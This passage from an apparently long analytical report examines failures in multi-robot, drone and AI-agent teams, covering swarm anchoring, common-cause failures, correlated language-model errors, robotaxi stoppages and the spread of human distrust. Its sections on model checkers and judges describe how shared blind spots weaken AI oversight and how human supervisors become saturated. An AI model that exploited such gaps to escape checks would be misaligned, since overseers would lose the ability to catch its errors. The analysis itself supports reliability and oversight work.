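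Crowding may be part of the problem. In *Pausing Makes Perfect*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka simulated swarms of 25 to 55 robots that started in the same small area, and made some of the robots stop. Healthy robots got stuck circling the stopped ones. The swarm of 25 could slowly escape even when a fifth of its robots had stopped, but a single stopped robot was enough to disturb the swarm of 55. The larger swarms were also denser, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of density.

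Partial failures hardly affect some swarms. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated robots that collected objects and returned them to a base. In one version, each robot always had its own position, while in the other it could work out its position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base. With ten healthy robots in an open space, each collected a median of ten objects in either version. When O'Keeffe gave six of the ten failing sensors, the four healthy robots still collected 11 each if they always had their own positions, but only five each if they relied on the chain. The faults were the same in both versions, so the difference seems to come from how the robots depended on one another.

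### Giving the work to others

A team can absorb a failure by reassigning the failed member's work. This raises the load on everyone else. If *n* members each work at a share *u* of their capacity and *m* of them fail, the load on each of the remaining members is

*un* / (*n* − *m*).

If ten drones are running at 75% of capacity and two fail, the load on the other eight rises to 94%. If a third fails, the load rises to 107%, and some images arrive late or not at all. The group can lose two drones only because the others have spare capacity. If a commander saves money by running all ten at 95%, a single failure pushes the other nine to about 106%.

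Having to work harder may also make the remaining members more likely to fail. Engineers describe this with load-sharing models. Winfield and Nembrini give the example of an aircraft that loses one of its four engines, so that each remaining engine must do a third more work to keep the total the same. They doubt that this kind of model fits their own swarm, because a robot on its way to a beacon works no harder when another robot fails, though it may have to work for longer. They think it may fit swarms that move or sort objects. It probably fits the survey drones too, because a drone that covers a neighbour's segment uses more of its battery.

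Helping the failed member directly has a similar drawback. In a simulation by Timmis and colleagues, healthy robots recharged immobile ones. Every robot started with 5,000 joules, and the nearest healthy robot could give up to 1,500. When three or four robots had failed, the swarm got closer to the beacon than it did without recharging, but it still didn't arrive. Some donors gave away so much energy that they failed too. Splitting the donation between three robots worked better for the donors when up to three robots had failed. With four or five failures, half of the swarm ended up with too little energy to move. The researchers then designed a more selective scheme based on granulomas, the clumps of cells that the immune system uses to wall off an infection.

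Reassignment also requires somebody to know that the work is not getting done. If a drone reports that it is covering its segment but its camera is out of focus, the others have no reason to take over. A dead drone is easier to replace because it stops reporting, so the others can tell that it has failed.

### Shutting the failed member out

If a failed robot causes trouble by influencing its neighbours, they could ignore it. Winfield and Nembrini suggested that robots should identify neighbours with partial failures and isolate them, as an immune system does with harmful cells. Identifying them is the hard part. In one earlier design, each robot flashes a light to show that it is working, and the others ignore any robot that stops flashing. Shefi and colleagues point out that this is of little use when a robot's motors fail but its light still works, which is the kind of failure that creates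 an anchor.

Watching a neighbour's movement is a better test, but a moving robot may not be able to tell whether its neighbour is moving. It sees only the relative velocity,

*v*(relative) = *v*(neighbour) − *v*(own),

and cheap robots are bad at measuring their own velocity. Shefi and colleagues found a solution in locusts, which alternate between walking and standing still. When a robot stands still, its own velocity is zero, so any movement it sees must be its neighbour's. Their simulated robots therefore paused every so often and noted which neighbours were moving. Once they set off again, they followed only those, and treated the rest as obstacles.

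The swarm could then get moving in a common direction even when a fifth of its members had stopped for good. But when every robot was healthy, the swarm did worse than before, because a robot that paused to look around appeared faulty to any neighbour pausing at the same time. To check this explanation, the researchers let the robots pause without ignoring anyone, and the loss disappeared, which showed that it came from excluding healthy members and not from the pauses.

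Ending each pause as soon as 70% of the visible neighbours were moving reduced mistakes. With this rule, the swarm could escape from the stopped robots at every size and failure rate tested. But it sometimes broke into smaller groups that headed in different directions, because the excluded robots had been the only link between them. A larger sensing range seemed to help, as long as robots could block one another's view, but the researchers call that result preliminary.

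Even a very accurate test can exclude many healthy members if a team repeats it often enough. Suppose a monitor checks each survey drone once a minute and wrongly flags a healthy one in one check out of a thousand. If the errors are independent and one flag is enough for exclusion, a healthy drone has about a 6% chance of being excluded during an hour's flight, which is more than the 5% chance that the drone fails. Waiting for two flags in a row would prevent nearly all of these mistakes, but a partly failed drone would then hold the swarm back for longer.

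A robot that the others ignore also remains physically present. O'Keeffe compared two ways of dealing with robots whose motors and sensors gradually wear out. In the first, the swarm shut down a faulty robot where it stood and sent a replacement from the base. In the second, the swarm tried to detect wear early enough for the robot to drive back to the base.

In an arena with three corridors, the robots that had shut down sometimes completely blocked the way to the objects. Even in the open, healthy robots had to spend time driving around them, and some of those healthy robots then broke down in the same place and made the obstacle bigger. There would have been fewer broken-down robots without replacements.

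O'Keeffe compared recalling robots early with shutting them down, in 11 combinations of swarm size, arena and navigation method. When both approaches used the same fault detector, early recall led to at least 64% more objects in ten of the combinations. This makes the advantage look bigger than it is, because the detector usually reported motor faults at a stage that suited early recall. When O'Keeffe instead compared early recall with shutting robots down at the best possible moment, using perfect detection, early recall did between 16% worse and 50% better in those ten combinations. It did much worse in both comparisons in the remaining combination, where five robots had to keep a chain to the base and were too few to do so.

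A robot recalled too early loses working time, while one recalled too late may not reach the base. It was usually best to recall a robot when its worst motor or sensor was at 60% to 80% of its original condition. Early recall can't help with sudden failures, such as a drone flying into a power line. The simulation also assumed that robots were fully repaired as soon as they reached the base, which a real army workshop couldn't guarantee.

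### Ignoring the odd one out

A third method leaves every member in the team but limits how much influence an unusual report can have. Say the drones combine their altimeter readings to decide how high they are. Nine altimeters read 100 metres, and a broken one reads 1,100. The mean is 200 metres, so a swarm meant to fly at 150 metres would descend by 50, to an actual height of 50 metres. If the software drops the highest and lowest readings before averaging the rest, the result, called a trimmed mean, is the correct 100 metres.

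But the software has to drop enough readings. If two of the ten altimeters read 1,100 metres and the software drops only one reading from each end, the result is 225 metres. The median, the middle of the sorted list, would stay correct with up to four such errors. Neither method does much about a reading that is wrong but plausible, such as 115 metres.

A more serious problem is that the unusual report may be correct. If nine drones report empty ground and the tenth reports a rocket launcher, a rule that discards extremes would throw out the most important observation of the flight. Discounting unusual reports makes sense when all the members measure the same quantity, such as the height of a tight formation, but not in a search, where ten drones are sent so that they see different things.

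Agreement is even harder to reach without a trusted member to collect the reports, because a faulty member may tell different teammates different things. In 1980, the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to guarantee agreement when *f* of them may be faulty in any way. A team of ten drones can therefore tolerate three faulty ones, but a team of nine can tolerate only two.

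A group of three can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose drone C tells drone A to turn back and drone B to carry on. B then tells A that C's instruction was to carry on. A can't tell whether C sent two different messages or B is misquoting C, because A would receive the same messages in either case. With a fourth drone, A, B and D can compare what C told them and follow the majority. Fewer members are needed if messages carry unforgeable digital signatures, because B could then prove what C had sent.

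Agreement methods protect a team from false information, so they would not have freed the robots on their way to the beacon. A robot with dead motors sends every neighbour the same correct signal about its position. Its neighbours could agree perfectly on where it is and still be anchored beside it, because their rules require them to stay close.

### Failures that nobody in the team notices

All three methods need some sign that a member is in trouble, and a team can miss signs that would be obvious to an outsider. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes three simulated helicopter pilots who were supposed to fly to a waypoint together. The scout would then go ahead to look for the enemy while the two attackers landed and waited for a signal. One attacker didn't detect the waypoint because its sensor failed, so it flew on towards the enemy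 with the scout while the other attacker landed.

None of the three noticed that anything was wrong. Each assumed the others were following the same plan, because nobody had sent a message saying otherwise. The faulty attacker could not have sent one, since it didn't know it had missed the waypoint. People who watched the simulation usually spotted such failures quickly. They didn't need to know about the sensor to see that something was wrong, because one attacker had landed and the other had not.

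The researchers collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter simulation and simulated robot football. The agents did not detect their own mistake in any of them. In a preliminary count, more than 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationship between agents, such as two teammates following different plans.

Kaminka and Tambe had agents infer their teammates' plans from their visible actions, because the pilots were in hostile territory, where they could not report constantly by radio, and in some cases the radio itself had failed. When the faulty attacker sees the other one land, it can infer that its teammate has stopped following the flight plan and must have detected the waypoint. It then knows that one of them is mistaken, and can correct itself or ask.

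The inference doesn't have to be exactly right. In one test, the scout had found the enemy and called the attackers forward, but they never got the message. The scout concluded that headquarters had ordered them to halt, when they were still waiting for its call. Its explanation was wrong, but it correctly detected that it and the attackers were no longer following the same plan. The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, a team whose members watch one another can detect every such disagreement without false alarms, even if they watch only certain key members. A single observer with uncertain information has to accept either missed failures or false alarms.

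The method detects disagreement, so it misses failures on which everyone agrees. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots keep waiting without disagreeing. The method would also have missed the anchored swarm, because every robot there was following the same rules. Those robots needed a check on whether they were getting closer to the beacon, rather than on whether they were acting as a team.

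Even a member that stops completely can still cause harm if the others don't avoid it. In July 2025, according to Reuters, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into the stalled boat's side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the second boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave, rides over the front of the stalled boat and appears to continue on its course.

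The boats came from different manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a longer version of the Reuters story, cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed this accident and an earlier one on a combination of software failures and human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomous software from outside suppliers. In the earlier accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water, from which he was rescued. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so it remains unclear whether, in the later accident, the second boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it and did not turn.

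## Failures that strike several members at once

When the second drone boat ran into the stalled one off California, the first boat's failure led to the second's. Team members can also fail together without affecting one another. Suppose the survey team brings a backup relay vehicle of the same make as the first and parks the two side by side in 50-degree heat. Both radios overheat within a few minutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness makes several members fail together.

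The same radios could instead fail in a chain, if the first overheats and the second then overheats because it has taken over the first one's traffic. In both cases, an investigator finds two failed radios and a log showing that they failed a few minutes apart. The order is weak evidence of a chain, because one radio will nearly always fail before the other even when the heat causes both failures. The investigator needs to know whether the second radio would have survived if the first had, and could probably find out by running a radio of the same type in the same heat with only its normal traffic.

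The remedy depends on whether the second radio failed from overload or from heat. Limiting how much traffic it accepts would keep the first failure from overloading it, but would not protect it from heat. Parking the second vehicle in the shade, or fitting a radio that tolerates higher temperatures, would deal with the heat, but too much traffic could still overload the radio.

Common causes are easy to leave off a map of who relies on whom. In the overheating case, both radios depend on cool air, which isn't a member of the team. Neither radio depends on the other, since each would have failed whatever the other did. The members of a team may also share a radio frequency, a software supplier or a mechanic. Thompson ranked this kind of dependence, called pooled dependence, as the weakest, but it can disable a member and its backup at once. Pooled dependence also explains why, in Yu and colleagues'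 experiments, an error did far more damage when every agent with the source material received it than when only one did.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which engineers developed for equipment with backups. Let *Q* be the chance that one component fails, and let β be the share of its failures that have a common cause. The component then fails from a common cause with probability β*Q* and on its own with probability (1 − β)*Q*. The model assumes that a common cause takes out every component in the group, so the chance that all *n* fail is approximately

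β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]^*n*.

Suppose each relay fails on 10% of missions and the team needs only one that works:

| Number of relays | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

When some failures are shared, a third relay adds little protection and a fourth almost none, because the first term in the formula stays at 1% however many relays the team buys. If all failures were independent, each extra relay would make a total loss ten times less likely. A team with three relays would therefore gain more from looking for what the relays have in common than from buying a fourth. Halving β would cut the chance of losing all three to about 0.6%.

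The beta-factor model can exaggerate the danger to a large group because it assumes that a common cause always takes out every member. According to a risk-analysis handbook from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, power companies have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, though it remains useful where data are scarce. In its own model, the NRC counts failures separately by how many components they affect. Suppose that of every 100 failures of a relay, 90 affect only that relay, seven also take out one other, and three take out all three. The chance of losing all three relays is then about 0.5%, less than half the beta-factor figure.

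Both models need records of past failures, and few armies can have many for a new kind of drone. An engineer can still check what the components share. The NRC handbook cites a standard that lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as factors analysts should consider. Buying from a second manufacturer addresses only one of these, and may not address even that one, because the handbook warns that two manufacturers may use the same design. In 1998, backup pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant failed together even though electric motors drove some of them and a steam turbine drove another. All had the same kind of packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft.

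### Different models, same mistakes

When all the agents in a team run on one language model, that model is an obvious common cause of failure. Using models from several companies helps only to the extent that the models fail on different tasks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In the second, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and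 one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Good examiners write wrong options that tempt people, so two models can choose the same wrong answer without having anything else in common. But a team has the same problem either way. If every model mistakes a blurred tank for a truck, the soldiers get the wrong answer whether the models share training data or the picture is misleading.

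Comparisons of this kind also have to allow for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. One common measure takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. They too found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models improved.

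Even a perfect measure of pairs cannot show how often a whole group fails. In this invented example, two teams of three models each answer four questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first team | Wrong in the second team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both teams, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair fails together once. But in the second team at least one model gets each question right, while in the first team every model gets question 1 wrong. The second team is better only if something can pick out the right answer. With a majority vote, the first team would get three questions right and the second only one.

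In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted about eight such problems (2.3%). Chen explains the gap with a formula in which some questions are too hard for every model and failures are otherwise independent. This formula has almost the same form as the beta-factor model. Adding models reduces the independent failures but does not help with questions that are too hard for all of them.

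Question format also affects how many shared failures a test reveals. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but all the models failed ten of them when Chen removed the options. Multiple choice probably hides shared ignorance, since one of many models is likely to guess correctly. Agents at work seldom get a list of options, so the result without them is probably the better guide. However, the counts are small, and some of the failures could be grading errors. A panel of five language models graded the science answers, and they may also have shared blind spots.

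### Checking with another model

A checker that shares the worker's weaknesses is like a backup radio of the same make. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical study of language-model teams, puts the share of errors that a checker catches at

*q*(1 − ρ),

where *q* is the share it would catch if it had none of the worker's weaknesses, and ρ is the chance that an error's cause affects both of them. Take the earlier checker that repairs half of the wrong results and spoils 5% of the right ones. It raised the accuracy of an agent that is right 90% of the time to 90.5%. If half of the errors have causes that also affect the checker, it repairs only a quarter of them, and accuracy falls to 88%. The team would be better off without it.

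Experiments support the idea that models are worse at catching their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

A different model may still be a biased judge. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen). All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

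A checker's ability may matter as much as its independence. *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, scored checkers on how well they separated wrong answers from right ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The overall score was 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 did the checking. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored only about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from GPT-5.4 being a better checker.

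A checker that is independent but weaker than the models it checks can fail badly. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of two stronger models, although it was independent of them. GPT-5 had more trouble catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than its own. A team that replaces a strong checker with a weaker one from another company may lose more in ability than it gains in independence.

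Two good, unrelated models will also fail together if they read the same bad data. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that somebody who sees only the checkers' reports cannot tell independent confirmation from several copies of the same evidence. If dirt on a drone's lens hides a rocket launcher, three programs analyzing its picture will all report empty ground, and a second drone with a clean lens would be more useful than a fourth program.

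Mixing models has helped in some tests of voting, but not in most. Chen tried every trio from a pool of 15 models. On a hard set of questions, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. But when the models were about equally good, three of them beat three attempts by the single best model by 2.7 points on average. On mathematics the gain was two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

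Differences between models can also be superficial. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a programming problem on which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the failures came from the same mistake of relying on a general rule of thumb instead of working through the structure of the input. Counting the patterns would therefore greatly overstate how independent the programs were.

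### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo froze in the middle of rides across the city, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. Some cars blocked the streets while they waited for an answer.

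Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. In February 2026, two months after the power cut, Waymo's *Advice not control* reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a worldwide fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars for each assistant, although the ratio in December may have been different. The assistants advise the cars and do not drive them.

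This ratio works as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes a minute to answer. Seventy assistants can then answer 70 requests a minute, and 3,000 cars that each ask once an hour send only 50 a minute. But if 800 cars in San Francisco ask in the same minute, the last one waits more than 11 minutes, even if all 70 assistants worldwide are helping that city. Staffing that is ample on an average day can therefore fall far short when one event affects many cars at once. These figures are only illustrative, because Waymo hasn't published the real times.

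The stoppage was partly a common-cause failure and partly a failure that spread. The dark lights led many cars to ask for help independently. Without a queue, each would have received an answer quickly and moved on. But the cars shared the same assistants, so each car's wait grew with the number of others that had asked, even though the cars passed nothing to one another.

The delays then affected people outside the fleet. According to a summary of a later hearing by the city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's account gives no number for the cars that got stuck. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary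 of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because it is sensible for a single car to ask for help when unsure. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

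Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests. It updated the whole fleet to give cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, a Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company could add remote assistants as demand rose. Reducing the requests is probably more important, since extra assistants take time to bring in and a power cut comes without warning. But the cars now all rely on the same kind of information, and if it is wrong, many of them may cross the same junctions with too little caution.

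It also addresses only one common cause. On July 4, 2026, crowds and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Some were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

In a larger stoppage, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu halted in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five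 minutes, but nobody came.

In San Francisco, the cars stopped because of an event outside the company. In Wuhan, the police statement points to a fault in Baidu's own system, but the cause was still under investigation on April 1, according to The Express Tribune (2026). If the fault was in a central computer or in software that every car ran, more remote assistants would not have prevented it. They might have shortened the wait, but the passengers also needed people who could reach the cars.

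China then stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not verify the report. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman and another safety expert, Missy Cummings, had called for extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size, so that its operator has to show it can handle a large-scale failure (Reuters, on LexisNexis, 2025). Fleet size is a reasonable trigger because a thousand cars stopping at once can close a city's roads, whereas ten would be a nuisance.

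Groups of software agents can overwhelm their supervisors in the same way. Reid and colleagues include human oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine. A person who approves purchases for 50 agents may manage easily when requests arrive one at a time. But if a supplier changes its prices overnight, all 50 agents may ask for approval at nine in the morning. The company has to decide in advance whether an agent that gets no answer should wait or go ahead. Waiting could stop the business for an hour, but going ahead would remove the check just when all the agents might be making the same mistake.

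## How one machine's failure changes the way people treat the others

A fault in one machine can also make a person stop trusting others that work properly. Suppose one of the survey team's ten drones has a damaged lens, and the analysis program keeps mistaking the marks in its images for rocket launchers. Each drone sends back 30 images, of which the program normally flags three, and the commander needs 20 seconds to study each one. If the commander stops trusting only the flags on the damaged drone's images, checking all 30 of them and the 27 flagged ones from the other nine drones takes 19 minutes. Losing trust in all the flags means checking all 300 images, which takes 100 minutes. The section waits the extra 81 minutes while the commander checks unflagged images from the nine working drones.

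A failure in one machine can lead people to neglect the working ones even if nobody distrusts them. The commander may be so busy with the damaged drone that they don't read a correct warning from another. Or the other drones may need permission to descend, and circle until the commander has dealt with the fault. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes a similar conflict for fighter pilots with an advanced autopilot, who have to divide their attention between monitoring it and their other tasks. The commander can probably attend to the other drones again once somebody has dealt with the fault, but distrust can last into the next mission.

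### Trust, reliance and compliance

The usual definition of trust in automation comes from John Lee and Katrina See. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) quotes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People do not always act on this attitude. A tired commander may use a program without trusting it much, because the alternative is looking through pictures for 100 minutes.

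Reliance broadly means acting on a machine's output. Researchers who study alarms use the word more narrowly and pair it with compliance. Someone *complies* with an alarm by responding when it sounds, and *relies* on it by carrying on with other work while it is silent. People can stop doing one and still do the other. A soldier who stops complying with a drone that works properly ignores its warning and may walk into an ambush, while one who stops relying on it keeps checking its pictures even when it has reported nothing, and mostly loses time.

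Assaad deliberately left trust out of *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, and her guidelines have no step for asking how people's reliance on each machine will change after something goes wrong.

The main question is whether a machine's failure lowers people's trust in that machine alone (*component-specific trust*) or in the others too (*system-wide trust*). Researchers call the loss of trust in the others the pull-down effect. It is usually smaller than the loss of trust in the machine that failed.

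### Experiments with gauges

Early evidence suggested that people trust each component of a system separately. In the 1990s, Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. As Lopez and colleagues recount, trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite. Their 36 participants did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone and also watched two gauges for signs of a fault. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids were not equally reliable. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both into a single estimate for the whole system. The two researchers also published a journal article on the question, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), in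 which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

With only two gauges, one bad aid is half of the system, so some general suspicion is understandable. Rice and a colleague therefore repeated the test with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids, and got a similar result. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) then used eight gauges. One aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and the unreliable version either raised false alarms or missed real faults.

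*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), a conference paper on the same design, reports that both false alarms and misses changed how people used the seven perfect aids. False alarms harmed both compliance and reliance more than misses did. The result for reliance is a little surprising, because a miss is direct evidence that silence can't be trusted. Perhaps false alarms annoy people more, or people notice them more often because they have to respond to a false alarm but can overlook a miss.

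For the survey team, this suggests that the drone with the damaged lens may harm the other nine more by raising false alarms than by overlooking launchers, even though a missed launcher is worse than a false alarm when each is considered alone. A designer who makes every drone more sensitive so that it misses less should therefore consider how false alarms affect the whole group, not just the drone that raises them.

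The size of the pull-down effect is harder to establish than its direction. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans online to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and all then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, with or without a faulty fuel warning light. The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in trust in the first survey and 33% in the second, after excluding variation attributed to other factors. Both figures are large, but they cover all five devices, including the one that failed, so the effect on the other four was presumably smaller.

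The same surveys also measured traits that might predict whose distrust spreads from a failed device to working ones. Age, sex, income and experience with automation did not predict this, but negative feelings about failing devices explained 21% and 18% of the differences in how much trust people lost in the working ones. This explains little, because saying that failures make you feel negative is close to saying that you lose trust after a failure. Participants also read the scenario before answering the question about their feelings, which may have influenced their answers.

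*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) reports an experiment closer to the survey team example. People supervised four simulated drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate, participants checked the labels more often and spent longer on each check, which is the delay described in the example above, but they still made more mistakes. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, though these were right every time.

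### Fighter pilots and their drones

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether the effect holds outside laboratory studies of students. In a realistic cockpit simulator, thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six missions, each with four drones. They watched the drones for errors, reported anything odd and picked one drone to strike a target on the ground. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone, and in the other two every drone worked perfectly.

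The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when they flew alongside a faulty one. The title of the study asks whether researchers have overstated the pull-down effect, and for experts the answer may be yes. But with only thirteen pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons himself said that others need to replicate the result. The pilots also had to spot and report errors, which must have made it easier to remember which drone had made them.

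The faulty drone increased the pilots' mental workload. One faulty machine can therefore take attention away from the others even when it doesn't reduce people's trust in them, although the experiment did not show that this affected the working drones.

Lopez and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the split in earlier studies, which may also explain why the pilots behaved so differently from the people watching gauges. The first is that people under pressure may not have had the capacity to judge each part of a system separately. Most experiments that found system-wide trust gave them a hard task, a second task or a time limit. The second is experience. Most participants have been undergraduates who used the system for less than an hour, whereas Lee and Moray's participants came back over several days. Experience seems the better explanation for the pilots, since they were busy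 too. If it is right, the soldiers most likely to stop trusting nine good drones are those in their first week with them.

### Helping people tell the machines apart

The most obvious remedy, showing people how well each machine is doing, helps but not enough. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave people information and feedback about four aids, each either 70% or 100% reliable. Performance improved, but people still largely treated the aids as one system. The drone operators in the study by Walliser and colleagues also had performance information. It kept them from trusting all four drones equally, but they still lost some trust in the three good ones.

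Changing the machines' appearance has done no better. In a 2018 experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, but distrust spread just as it had before. Lyons's team gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities. This made no difference to the pilots either, though there was little pull-down effect to remove.

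Lopez and colleagues tried voices. Their 82 students used a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms, by hand or through a voice assistant. For half of the students, one assistant ran the whole house. For the rest, each room had its own assistant with its own name and voice. Everything worked perfectly for 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room lights responded correctly only 60% of the time. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 before and after the change:

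| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other three rooms, before | Other three rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, only trust in the living room changed significantly. The researchers take this as the first evidence that such a design can produce component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the living room changed and trust in the other rooms rose. The other rooms seem to have looked good by comparison with the living room. This is the reverse of the pull-down effect, and it isn't obvious that designers need to prevent it.

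The other three rooms worked every time, so a well-informed user would have trusted them almost completely. By that standard, the trust of students with one voice ended up more accurate than that of students with four. Lopez and colleagues consider this reading and prefer their own, because trust in the working rooms had changed while their reliability had not. But trust in a perfect system might well rise with practice anyway, and the study had no group whose lights worked throughout to test this.

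The number of voices also had no reliable effect on behaviour. Students with one voice increased their use of automation in the sound rooms from about 34% of trials to 51%, while those with four stayed at about 35%. People varied so much that this difference could be chance (*p* = 0.295).

### How distrust passes between people

In most of these experiments, one person works alone, but people in a team also tell one another about the machines they use. A sergeant who has never used a drone may refuse to follow it because a corporal had trouble with it. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) notes that very few studies examine trust in teams with several people and several robots.

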